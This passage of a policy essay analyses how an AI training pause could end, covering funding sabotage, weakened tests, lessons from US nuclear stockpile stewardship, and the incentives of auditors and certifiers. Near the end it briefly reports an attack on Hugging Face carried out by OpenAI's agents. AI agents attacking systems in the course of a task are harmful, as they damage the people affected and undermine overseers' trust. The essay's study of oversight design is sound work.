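Opponents of AI can prolong a pause by getting the funding for a single deliverable cut. The draft safeguard above costs about $210 million, roughly 2 per cent of the programme's budget. Suppose opponents persuade a legislature to cut that funding, and the safeguard's chance of success falls from 80 to 40 per cent. If all five deliverables are required, the chance of ending the pause on time falls from 33 to 16 per cent. If any four are enough, it falls from 74 to 57 per cent. Flexible rules are therefore harder to sabotage, and funding for essential deliverables needs the most protection.

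If the restrictions lifted automatically whenever the work was short of funds, a government that wanted faster AI development could end the pause by cutting the budget. A better rule would guarantee each deliverable's funding in the original law. If funding still fell below 90 per cent of the planned amount, developers could make up the difference by paying into the laboratory's general account, but would have no say over its staff or tests. The legislature would also have to vote within six months on whether to restore the funding, replace the deliverable or drop it. This would not prevent legislators from stalling, but it would put their decisions on the record.

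### Box-ticking, weaker tests and moving requirements

People can also weaken a requirement without touching its budget by changing what counts as finished. The simplest way is for the owner to produce something that matches the wording of the requirement but does little else. The remedy is to test the work with questions the owner hasn't seen and have a second team repeat part of the test. The owner should also have to publish failed trials, because otherwise a laboratory could test many versions of a safeguard and report only the one that happened to do well.

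Repeated attempts cause the same problem in the official test. Suppose a bad safeguard has a 10 per cent chance of passing by luck. Its chance of passing at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. The law could require two passes in a row with different questions, which would lower the chance of passing by luck to 1 per cent for any given pair of tests.

Weakening the test is more direct and often has a respectable argument behind it. New Jersey used to require new reactors to have a waste disposal plan that met federal standards. The governor's office called this "an outdated standard that cannot be met", and in 2026 the state began accepting safe storage instead, according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause*. Storage may well be good enough for some decades, but it is a different result from disposal.

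An AI agency under pressure could similarly weaken its standard from "nobody gets a usable answer" to "the developer monitors for misuse". To make this harder, the law should set the standard before the work begins. If the agency lowers it, the law should require the agency to publish its reasons and the results under the old standard. A six-month wait before the new standard applies would give outside researchers time to object. Sometimes they will agree with the agency that the old standard was impossible or pointless.

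People who want the pause to last can use the equivalent tactic of adding requirements. The original law should therefore list every requirement and allow additions only when someone presents new evidence of danger, since new models may bring dangers that nobody foresaw. Any addition should have all seven parts of a deliverable, including its own funding and owner, and should expire after a year unless the legislature votes to keep it. Such a rule could have helped the whaling countries in 1992, when inspection became a condition before anyone had agreed who would pay for it.

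## A funded programme under a ban: US nuclear weapons after testing stopped

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in September 1992. Unlike the whaling moratorium, this halt came with a large budget for technical work, a promise to stay ready to resume testing, and a yearly assessment of whether the work was succeeding.

The work was meant to keep existing weapons in good order without testing them, so its success would let the ban last indefinitely. Preparation during an AI pause should instead make it safe to start training again, so that the ban can end.

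### The safeguards of 1963

The arrangement grew out of the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, worried that the treaty would produce "euphoria" and that the United States would let down its guard against the Soviet Union. Medalia (2009), in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, lists the four "safeguards" they demanded in return for their support:

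| Promise in 1963 | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| An aggressive programme of underground tests | Continued until 1992 |
| Modern laboratories that attract and keep scientists | Continued |
| Facilities to resume atmospheric tests promptly | Weakened in 1976, abolished in 1993 |
| Better monitoring of Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity | Continued, and later extended to other countries |

President Kennedy gave Senate leaders "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" in a letter of September 10. The letter helped win over the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen. In a speech that appears in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, one senator cited the president's assurance that the country would stay ready to resume tests in the air and the sea. Two weeks after the letter, the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

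That readiness did not last, because underground tests proved so useful that atmospheric ones mattered less, staying ready was expensive, and the public would probably have objected to a new atmospheric test. In January 1976 President Ford dropped the word "promptly" and kept only a "basic capability" to resume atmospheric testing. In 1993 Congress barred the government from spending anything on that capability.

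Giving up a capability that nobody needed was probably right, but the senators who had relied on it did not get to vote on that decision in 1976. An AI law could easily contain a similar promise, such as a promise that a regulator will stay ready to reimpose restrictions after they are lifted. If nobody expects to use that power, the staff and equipment for it will probably disappear too. The law should therefore schedule regular exercises and give them their own budget.

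### The moratorium and the Stockpile Stewardship Program

Congress halted underground tests in 1992 by putting a nine-month moratorium in a spending law, and President Clinton announced in July 1993 that testing would not resume. Later that year Congress set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program to preserve the skills needed to design, build and check nuclear weapons. Its staff take sample warheads out of service and examine them, run computer simulations and laboratory experiments, and refurbish old warheads.

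In 1995 Clinton announced six new safeguards as conditions for supporting a treaty that would ban all nuclear explosions. In five of them, he promised to maintain the stewardship programme, modern laboratories, a basic ability to resume testing, research on detecting other countries' tests, and intelligence on those countries' weapons. Under the sixth, the president would be prepared to leave the treaty and test again if the defence and energy secretaries could no longer certify a critical type of weapon.

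In 1999 senators agreed unanimously to make a version of these safeguards binding on future presidents, but then rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, so the binding version never took effect. Congress kept increasing the programme's budget anyway, which suggests that political support mattered more than the legal status of the promises.

The safeguards were also vaguely worded. They required the government to "maintain" laboratories and "continue" research but did not state how much would be enough, so the treaty's supporters and opponents could disagree about whether the country had kept its word. Medalia suggests adding concrete measures, but he sees problems with many of the obvious ones, such as a guaranteed budget, which measures what goes into a programme rather than what it produces.

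### What kept the money coming

Congress gave the programme $68.9 billion from fiscal 1996 to 2008, or about $5.3 billion a year, slightly more on average than presidents requested. During the Cold War, the government spent an average of $4.26 billion a year, in 2003 dollars, on developing, testing and producing nuclear weapons, according to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Expenditures for Nuclear Weapons Research, Development, Testing, and Production, 1948-1998*. Average spending was therefore higher after testing stopped, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same work.

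Part of the explanation is local. Of the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos is in New Mexico, Lawrence Livermore is in California, and Sandia has sites in both states. Pete Domenici, a senator from New Mexico, had a home-state reason to want the laboratories funded whether or not the test-ban treaty passed. He voted against the treaty in 1999 and co-signed a letter in 2008 urging President Bush to halt a decline in the nuclear deterrent.

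Treaties gave other senators leverage because ratification needs a two-thirds majority. Medalia points out that the last senator needed to reach that majority has immense power to demand conditions. The yearly assessment probably helped too, by bringing the state of the weapons to the president's attention even when no treaty was before the Senate.

Despite this support, the programme lost about 20 per cent of its purchasing power between 2005 and 2010, according to the *November 2010 Update to the National Defense Authorization Act of FY2010* (2010), an official funding plan.

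### The ten-year plan for New START

The Obama administration wrote that plan while it was seeking Republican votes for New START, a treaty with Russia to reduce long-range nuclear weapons. Reif (2013), in *Fact Sheet*, describes it as part of the effort to win those votes. The first version, in May 2010, proposed $80 billion over ten years for the weapons programme, and the November update raised this to about $85 billion. Linton Brooks, who used to run the programme, said "I'd have killed for that budget", according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

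The Senate's commitment to provide the money was not binding, according to the Arms Control Association. But if Congress provided less than the plan called for, the president had to report the shortfall within 60 days of identifying it. Under the U.S. Code's *Nuclear force reductions*, the report had to explain how to deal with the shortfall, how it affected the nuclear forces, and whether staying in New START still served the national interest.

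The table compares the plan with what Congress provided. The yearly amounts come from the 2011 to 2016 editions of the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* and from a 2019 report by the same service. The last column assumes that prices rose by 2 per cent a year.

| Fiscal year | Planned in November 2010 ($ billion) | Provided ($ billion) | Provided, in 2010 dollars ($ billion) |
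|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–1991 average | – | – | 4.9 |
| 1996–2008 average | – | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| 2005 (implied by the 20% loss) | – | – | 8.0 |
| 2010 | – | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 2011 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| 2012 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| 2013 | 7.9 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| 2014 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| 2015 | 8.7 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| 2016 | 8.9 | 8.8 | 7.9 |
| 2019 | 9.4–9.6 | 11.1 | 9.3 |

From 2011 to 2016 Congress provided 94 per cent of the planned money. A cut of $416 million in 2012 triggered the duty to report. The administration then requested $7.58 billion for 2013, about $300 million less than it had planned. That year's stopgap law funded the programme's request in full while holding most other energy programmes near their old budgets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development*. Automatic cuts and a rescission still reduced the final amount to $6.97 billion.

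By 2019 the budget was well above the plan. Some of the programme's largest projects also cost far more than expected, so the higher budget doesn't mean that the programme did more than it had promised.

### Late and over budget

The best-known example is the National Ignition Facility at Livermore, which focuses 192 laser beams on a tiny capsule of nuclear fuel. Its main goal was ignition, in which the fuel releases more energy than the lasers deliver and briefly reproduces conditions inside a nuclear explosion. The estimates below come from GAO's *National Ignition Facility* (2000), and the final cost comes from Physics Today's *GAO uncovers more cost overruns and delays at National Ignition Facility* (2010).

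| | Cost ($ billion) | Completion | Ignition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate, 1995 | 2.1 | 2002 | 2003 |
| Revised estimate, 2000 | 3.3 (GAO: 3.9) | 2008 | 2010 |
| Outcome | 3.5 | 2009 | December 2022 |

GAO blamed poor management at the laboratory and weak oversight by the Energy Department. The original budget set aside too little for unexpected costs, and the project manager had little experience of large projects. Livermore's laser director kept assuring Congress and the department that the project was on schedule while his staff were briefing him on serious problems.

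In September 1999 a congressional committee told the department to produce a new cost and schedule by June 2000 or prepare to terminate the project. The department sent interim figures but no termination plan, and the project went ahead. A threat to cancel work that everyone calls essential is hard to believe, so a rule that cancels such work after a missed deadline is unlikely to make an AI laboratory meet that deadline.

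The energy secretary decided to pay for the overrun out of the existing weapons budget, without fully disclosing which other programmes would lose money. If the reference programme's secure testing facilities also overran by two-thirds, they would need about $370 million more over five years, which is more than the total cost of the biological safeguard drafted in the previous section. The programme should keep a reserve for construction and publish any transfer of money from research to buildings.

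Ignition came 19 years later than Livermore first estimated, but officials continued to judge the weapons reliable without it. An AI pause that ended only when researchers reached a similar milestone could last just as long past its planned end. A drafter should make the end of the restrictions depend on the result people need, and leave researchers free to choose how to reach it.

The Uranium Processing Facility in Tennessee, which the 2010 plan promised to fund fully, has also gone badly over budget. Its design was about 10 per cent complete when officials made their first ten-year estimate. Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026) reports overruns of $4.8 billion on the weapons agency's major construction projects by June 2025. GAO attributes about 80 per cent of that to two buildings at the uranium facility.

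The refurbishment of the W76, the most common American warhead, has gone better. Barry Hannah, who chaired the group overseeing it, called the work excellent in technology, schedule and cost. He was judging his own project, but he also admitted that his team had to work hard to relearn how to make one of the original materials.

### The laboratory directors' yearly assessment

Every year since 1996, the defence and energy secretaries have reported to the president on whether the weapons are safe and reliable without testing. By 2009 they had given 13 assessments, all favourable. The directors of the three laboratories and the commander of the nuclear forces advise the secretaries.

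The directors are therefore judging work that their budgets depend on. In April 2008 the director of Los Alamos told senators that rising costs and tight budgets put "the fundamental premise of Stockpile Stewardship" at risk. Livermore's director complained about cuts to weapons simulation. A director has reason to report that the weapons are sound, because this shows the programme works. A director also has reason to warn that they may not stay sound without more money.

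The reply is that nobody else knows enough, since the designs are secret and the evidence is hard to interpret. The financial incentive is also mixed, because finding a fault could bring a laboratory more money for repairs. The military commander, who may have to rely on the weapons, has no laboratory to protect. The rejected 1999 safeguards would have added written reasons and any minority views. Medalia suggests that people with other perspectives testify to Congress alongside the directors.

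These are reasonable protections against dishonest assessments, but they do less to prevent assessments based on too little evidence. Between 2005 and 2009, funding for examining sample warheads fell by 27 per cent after inflation, while the favourable assessments continued. In 2010 the government raised this funding from $158 million to $239 million because of what it called "chronic underfunding". The weapons may well have been sound throughout, but officials kept giving the same answer while less money was spent on checking it. An AI law should protect the testing budget separately and require each assessment to state how much testing it is based on.

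### Readiness to test again

The government still has to be able to resume underground testing. The weapons agency's plan for fiscal 2018 allowed six to ten months to prepare a simple test and two to three years for one with full instruments. Hannah thought skills were being lost and proposed a yearly exercise in which crews would prepare a shaft, lower a dummy device and seal it in.

The political argument over testing has never ended either. In 2009 Mitch McConnell, then the Senate Republican leader, said that only tests or a new generation of warheads could ensure the stockpile's safety. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, but his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In February 2026 American officials accused China of a secret explosive test in 2020,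 which China denied. Americans still disagree about whether to test again after three decades of favourable assessments, so supporters of an AI pause should expect a similar argument however well the preparation goes.

### What could carry over to an AI pause

The Joint Chiefs accepted a treaty they distrusted because they got a technical programme in return. A similar bargain might persuade legislators who fear that an AI pause would leave their country behind to accept one, if it came with funding for secure computing, skilled staff and better intelligence on foreign AI projects.

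A funding schedule with a duty to report shortfalls is also worth copying, with two changes. The New START report had to address whether a shortfall was a reason to leave the treaty, and the sixth safeguard treated a loss of confidence in the weapons as a reason to test again. In an AI pause, rules like these would reward people for underfunding the preparation, so the report should instead set out how to restore the money. The duty to report should also last as long as the programme does. The nuclear duty applied only while New START was in force, and the treaty could last only until February 2026.

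The steady demand for the work would be much harder to reproduce in an AI pause. The armed forces need working warheads every year, whether or not the Senate is debating a treaty, and would notice if the laboratories failed to maintain them. AI preparation has no comparable customer. Government departments that use frontier models might pay to test and secure them, but would have less reason to pay for basic alignment research or vaccines.

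Spreading laboratories and testing sites across several states would give some senators a lasting reason to defend them. But the weapons programme's 2019 budget was more than five times the reference programme's, so it could support many more jobs.

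## Who certifies that the conditions are met

Even a carefully worded condition leaves its certifier room for judgement. If paid testers fail to break a biological safeguard in 30,000 hours, the certifier still has to decide whether they were skilled enough, and whether the developer gave them the model it plans to release. A certifier whose budget depends on the pause, or on the companies that want it to end, may answer such questions in whichever way protects its budget.

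### The candidates

| Certifier | What it knows | Who appoints it | Who pays it | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Secret intelligence, plus whatever the law lets it inspect | The president or a minister | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | Too early if the government wants growth; too late if officials fear blame |
| Treaty body | What member states let it see | Member states | Member states | Too late, if every member must agree |
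| Expert council | The research, but little about unreleased models | A government, or the parties to a treaty | Usually the appointing body | Too late if members' own research depends on the programme |
| Licensed private auditors | What the developer shows them | Usually the developer, from an approved list | Usually the developer | Too early |
| Developers | The most | Their boards | Their customers and investors | Too early |
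| Legislature | Other people's summaries | Voters | Taxpayers | Either, depending on who holds power |

Developers know their models best, but they also gain the most from certifying them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a way to use their knowledge without letting them decide. The developer writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An outside reviewer checks it, and a regulator or the company's board makes the decision. The nuclear industry also uses safety cases. This process is weakened because the reviewer mostly sees evidence the developer selected. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's AI law separate from its own safety policy. He takes this as a sign that a company will, if necessary, write one document for the law and keep another for real use.

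An agency can demand evidence that a company would rather not show, but its political superiors can silence it. According to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, most staff at CAISI were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis that followed Anthropic's Mythos model, and could not talk to other agencies. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would have the Defense Department use federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. The centres would not need developers' money, but they would depend on the department to renew their contracts.

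An expert council's influence is limited by its legal powers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts binding authority over decisions such as whether to train a new model. Finke's council of experts, by contrast, would need governments to accept its answers. Either body would have trouble finding neutral members, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or hope to.

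A vote of the legislature has the best claim to democratic authority, but the result would depend heavily on how the law was written. Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, and that overriding a veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. If the pause lasts until Congress votes to end it, 41 senators can keep it going. If it expires unless Congress renews it, 41 senators can end it, and so can a president whose veto is not overridden. In both cases a minority can decide the outcome regardless of the evidence, so the legislature is better suited to choosing the certifier than to certifying the conditions itself.

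Lifland and colleagues list some less obvious auditors, including whistleblowers, AI systems and representatives of rival companies. Rivals would know where to look for faults. But if one decision lifts the pause for everyone, they too want the company they are checking to pass. They are more useful when the decision concerns a single company, though they would then have a reason to exaggerate its faults.

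### A simple decision rule

Suppose that wrongly keeping the pause until the next review costs society 1 unit, and wrongly lifting it costs 9. Let p be the probability that lifting it is safe. Certifying then has an expected cost of 9(1 − p), and refusing has an expected cost of p. Certifying is better when

p > 9(1 − p), or p > 90%

Now suppose certifying also costs the certifier something personally, c, measured in the same units. It will certify when

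p > 9(1 − p) + c, or p > (9 + c) / 10

| What certifying does to the certifier | c | Certifies when the probability of safety exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 90% |
| Ends its budget | 0.5 | 95% |
| Costs it as much as wrongly keeping the pause costs society | 1 | 100%, so never |
| Pleases the companies that pay its fees | −2 | 70% |
| Gains it as much as wrongly lifting the pause costs society | −9 | 0%, so always |

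The harm a body's private interest does to the public is never larger than the interest itself. At 70 per cent, the body that pleases its fee-payers is just willing to lift the pause. The expected loss is 2.7 if the pause is lifted and 0.7 if it is kept, so the public is worse off by 2. At just under 95 per cent, the body protecting its budget refuses to lift the pause. The expected loss is then 0.95 instead of 0.45, so the public is worse off by 0.5.

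This is reassuring only if the certifier gives full weight to the public's losses, and an official who personally bears very little of them may not. If a certifier gives those losses a quarter of their proper weight, its private interest counts four times as much relative to them. The body that pleases its fee-payers then certifies when it is only 10 per cent confident that the conditions are met, and the body protecting its budget never certifies.

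The 9-to-1 ratio is an assumption. Someone who thinks a mistake could end in extinction might choose 99 to 1, which requires a 99 per cent chance that the model is safe. Nobody can estimate the safety of an untrained model that precisely. A certifier that wants to say yes will probably choose the most optimistic of several defensible estimates rather than announce a lower standard.

Lifland and colleagues would reduce this problem by having several outside assessors estimate the risk and taking a weighted average, with the same weights for every company. But one compliant assessor could raise the average enough to lift the restrictions. If two assessors put the probability of safety at 86 and 87 per cent and a compliant third says 99, the average is 91 and the restrictions lift. Using the median, 87, would keep them in place. The median would also ignore a lone assessor who had found a real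 danger, however, so the certifier should have to answer any outlying estimate in writing. Lifland and colleagues point out that METR's existing risk report contains no numerical estimates, so even an experienced assessor would be doing something new.

### Bodies that live off the pause

The reference programme would pay about 2,000 researchers and engineers. If its budget ends with the pause, a laboratory director who certifies the last deliverable also closes the laboratory. The director could honestly delay this by asking for one more year of tests, which sounds responsible because there is always another danger to study. Directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories had a similar conflict of interest when they assessed work that their budgets depended on.

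The incentive is weaker for ordinary staff, because developers would hire again once training resumed, probably at higher pay. It is strongest for managers, nonprofits that rely on the grants, and any testing company built around the programme. A levy that runs for five years whatever happens removes most of the problem in the early years. The problem returns in the fifth year unless the law has already settled what follows the levy.

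### What happened when Gujarat stopped letting plants choose their auditors

The best evidence on who should pay an auditor comes from a two-year experiment on factory pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Many plants in Gujarat had to submit a yearly pollution audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

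The experiment covered 473 plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed the system by assigning auditors at random and paying them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated some of the pollution measurements to check the auditors' readings, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, tiny pieces of soot and dust. The true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters improved.

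The main lesson for an AI pause is that wanting to keep a customer is enough to bias an auditor, even without a bonus for a favourable report. A law that bans only payment by result therefore leaves most of the problem unsolved.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. AI is also a harder case, because Gujarat had hundreds of plants and a physical quantity to measure, whereas a pause might involve five developers and three competent auditors. A developer could try to stay on good terms with all three. The nearest equivalent of a repeat measurement would be for the agency to plant a fault in a model and see whether the auditors found it. That would test their competence and their willingness to report bad news, though only for kinds of fault somebody already knows how to plant.

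### Drug approvals and deadlines

American drug companies have paid fees for the review of their products since 1992. In return, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agreed to target dates for its decisions, originally 12 months for an ordinary application and six for a priority one. The FDA keeps the fee whether or not it approves the drug. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, after the agency negotiates with the industry, so the FDA has a reason to meet its targets.

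*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drug approvals bunched in the last two months before a review deadline. The odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in those months as for other drugs. Few drugs are withdrawn, so the estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

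FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that the agency's own records did not support the finding. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data and stood by the main result. In 2012 he and another group of co-authors published *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, which again linked approvals just before the deadline to later safety problems. Difficult drugs may take longer to review and also cause more safety problems afterwards, which would explain part of the pattern. The bunching of approvals before the deadline is much less disputed than its effect on safety.

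Philipson, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimate that faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life by giving patients quicker access to new drugs, and that drugs later withdrawn led to the loss of at most 56,000. If they are right, the programme was worth having even if Carpenter's finding is correct. An AI certifier could not count on the benefits of speed outweighing the harms, because the worst AI model approved in error could harm everyone, not only its users as a drug does.

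Carpenter's work is mainly evidence about deadlines, though it is often cited against user fees. An AI certifier paid entirely by taxpayers could also make rushed mistakes if it had 90 days to review a model and too few staff. A missed deadline should therefore lead to a published explanation and a short extension, never to automatic approval.

### The nuclear regulator's fees

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. It bills applicants by the hour for reviews and charges operating reactors an annual fee. Applicants suspect that the agency gains by taking longer, which is the opposite of the complaint about the FDA. The suspicion is partly misplaced, because Congress fixes the commission's total budget and a larger bill for one applicant mostly reduces what the others pay. In 2024 Congress ordered lower hourly rates for developers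 of advanced reactors.

The commission's best-known lapse of recent decades shows a different kind of pressure. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio by the end of the year for an inspection, but then let it run until February. Workers found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the coolant. The commission's inspector general concluded that the staff had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

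One reactor's fees are a small part of the commission's income, so fee funding probably did not cause this. The officials knew exactly what a shutdown would cost the company, but the danger was uncertain. Even an AI certifier paid from taxes would be in the same position whenever a developer reported how much another month of waiting would cost.

### What the new state laws require

The state laws passed in 2026 mostly leave the relationship between auditor and developer as it was in Gujarat before the experiment.

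California's SB 813, signed on September 9, gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as expert in AI risk. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the company being audited may pay them at market rates, provided the payment does not depend on the result. The bill does not require any developer to hire one. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit counts as evidence but does not settle the case.

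Under an early version of SB 813, courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Legislators were right to drop this presumption, because it would have given developers a good reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

AB 1405, which became law the same day, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, auditors must register before conducting the audits it covers. They must avoid conflicts of interest, sign a statement that each audit followed the rules, and not seek or accept a job with the company while they are auditing it. A draft summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) would also have barred them from working there for 12 months afterwards. Under the final version, an auditor could apparently apply for a job at the developer as soon as the audit ends. Auditors' registration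 fees go into a dedicated fund, but the agency can't spend them without an appropriation. The Nuclear Waste Fund had the same restriction, though it involved far more money.

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 1, 2028, its SB 315 will require a large frontier developer to retain an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) puts the threshold for a large developer at $500 million of revenue in the previous year, and the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The $3 million penalty is about what Anthropic earns in 23 minutes at its latest rate.

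The duty quoted in DLA Piper (2026) is to audit compliance with the law's section on frontier AI frameworks. A framework is the developer's own set of procedures for managing catastrophic risks. The developer therefore writes much of the standard as well as hiring the auditor, and it might well pass by following an undemanding framework.

None of these laws requires anyone to decide whether it is safe to train a more capable model. A drafter could use California's register to find auditors and Illinois's audits as evidence, but would still have to create the certifier.

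### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's licensed testers, backed by a government power to block training, come closer to certifying that the conditions are met. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, observes that this is close to a licence to train. The tests would cover biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret decisions. The government could presumably withdraw the licence of a tester that passed everything. But a developer that could choose among licensed testers would still favour the most lenient one, so the agency should choose the tester.

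Amodei also reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and he says the White House accord advocates similar steps across the industry. The accord is voluntary, so a company that disliked its evaluators' findings could withdraw their access without breaking the law.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks embedded evaluators will fail. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that supervisors sit inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. In his view, an evaluator who does similar work at the next desk for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and an evaluator who earns a similar salary will probably be paid by people with a stake in the company. He expects the evaluators to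 end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

His argument is strong against evaluators whose only power is to write a report for the company that lets them in. It is weaker if the law guarantees their access and a public fund pays them well. Banning evaluators from joining the developer for a year or two would address much of the remaining problem, but the ban would also make recruitment harder, since the chance of a later job at a developer is one reason to accept a modest salary.

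METR, the evaluator most often named for this role, has already faced this problem on a small scale. Its investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that the investigation also relied on a model from the same family as the attackers. There is no sign that the credits or the model changed the findings, and without the credits METR might have found much less. But $400,000 is only 0.02 per cent of the reference programme's yearly budget, so a public fund could easily cover such costs and remove the doubt that the credits raise.

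The larger difficulty is that most of the institutions do not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of OpenAI's proposed federal framework, which depends on measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that somebody still has to create. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for rapid growth in the number of auditors, credible oversight of them, and standard levels of assurance so that everyone knows what an audit can and cannot show. A pause law could name the level it requires. It should also make setting up the certifier the first deliverable, with its own budget and deadline, because the other deliverables cannot count until someone can judge them.

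### Protections and what they cost

**The certifier should be separate from the laboratories that build the safeguards.** It would have its own staff, leadership and budget, and would decide whether the safeguards worked. If it employed 150 people at $400,000 each, it would cost $60 million a year, or 3 per cent of the reference programme. The greater loss would be the research those people could otherwise have done. The certifier would also know less about each safeguard than the people who built it, so the law should give it access to the laboratories' records and failed experiments.

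**The certifier should have funding for a fixed term that outlasts the pause.** This brings c close to zero for a body that would otherwise lose its budget by certifying that the conditions are met. Two further years would cost $120 million and would cover monitoring of the first models trained after the restart, which somebody has to do. But a fixed term also means paying for a full staff even if the pause ends early and the work shrinks. If developers contribute, their money should go into a common pool, as in Gujarat, and the agency should assign the auditors.

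**The certifier should publish its reasons and any dissents.** *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends formal channels for dissent inside a development project, and a certifier needs them just as much. Published dissents help legislators and journalists see which parts of a decision to examine, and make it harder to conceal a weak decision with a confident summary. Some of the evidence would help attackers, so the certifier would also have to prepare a secret version, which takes time and lets it hide embarrassing material. Members may also become more cautious when their names are attached to a decision, because they could easily be blamed for a disaster after a "yes", while few people would notice the treatments or discoveries lost after a "no".

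**The law should set a default for deadlock.** If lifting the restrictions requires 90 per cent confidence, they should stay when the certifier can't decide, since evenly split experts are unlikely to be that confident collectively. But this default gives anyone who wants the pause to last a reason to stop the certifier from working, most simply by leaving its seats empty. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, lacked the members it needed to decide cases from January 2017 until March 2022. The law should therefore name substitutes in advance and refer any question still undecided after 90 days to a second panel. Keeping that panel ready would cost a few million dollars a year, and companies would try to get their cases before whichever body seemed friendlier.

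The threshold also depends on how soon the next review comes. The 90 per cent figure assumes that a mistaken refusal does 1 unit of harm. If a refused developer can try again after half the time, the harm falls to 0.5 and the threshold should rise to 95 per cent (9 / 9.5). If a refusal extended the pause for five times as long, the harm would be 5, and even an honest certifier should lift the restrictions at 64 per cent (9 / 14). Rare reviews therefore give even a careful certifier reason to take larger risks. Frequent reviews cost more, at about $10 million for each official test of the biological safeguard, and give a bad safeguard more chances to pass by luck.

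**The rules should allow the restrictions to return.** If reimposing them quickly could halve the harm from wrongly lifting the pause, from 9 to 4.5, the certifier could reasonably accept 82 per cent confidence (4.5 / 5.5) that the conditions are met. This works only for harm that develops slowly. Nobody can recall a model that thieves have copied, and a certifier that relied on a power it could not use in time would be lowering its standard without reducing the harm.

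The body that certified a safeguard has a reason not to admit that it was wrong, so a different official, such as an inspector with access to incident reports, should be able to reimpose the restrictions for up to 90 days while the certifier reviews its decision. Even if nobody used this power, lenders would charge more to finance a data centre that might have to stop training at a day's notice, and some projects would not go ahead. The law could limit these effects by listing the kinds of evidence that justify a halt and by letting developers keep serving customers with models that the evidence does not concern.
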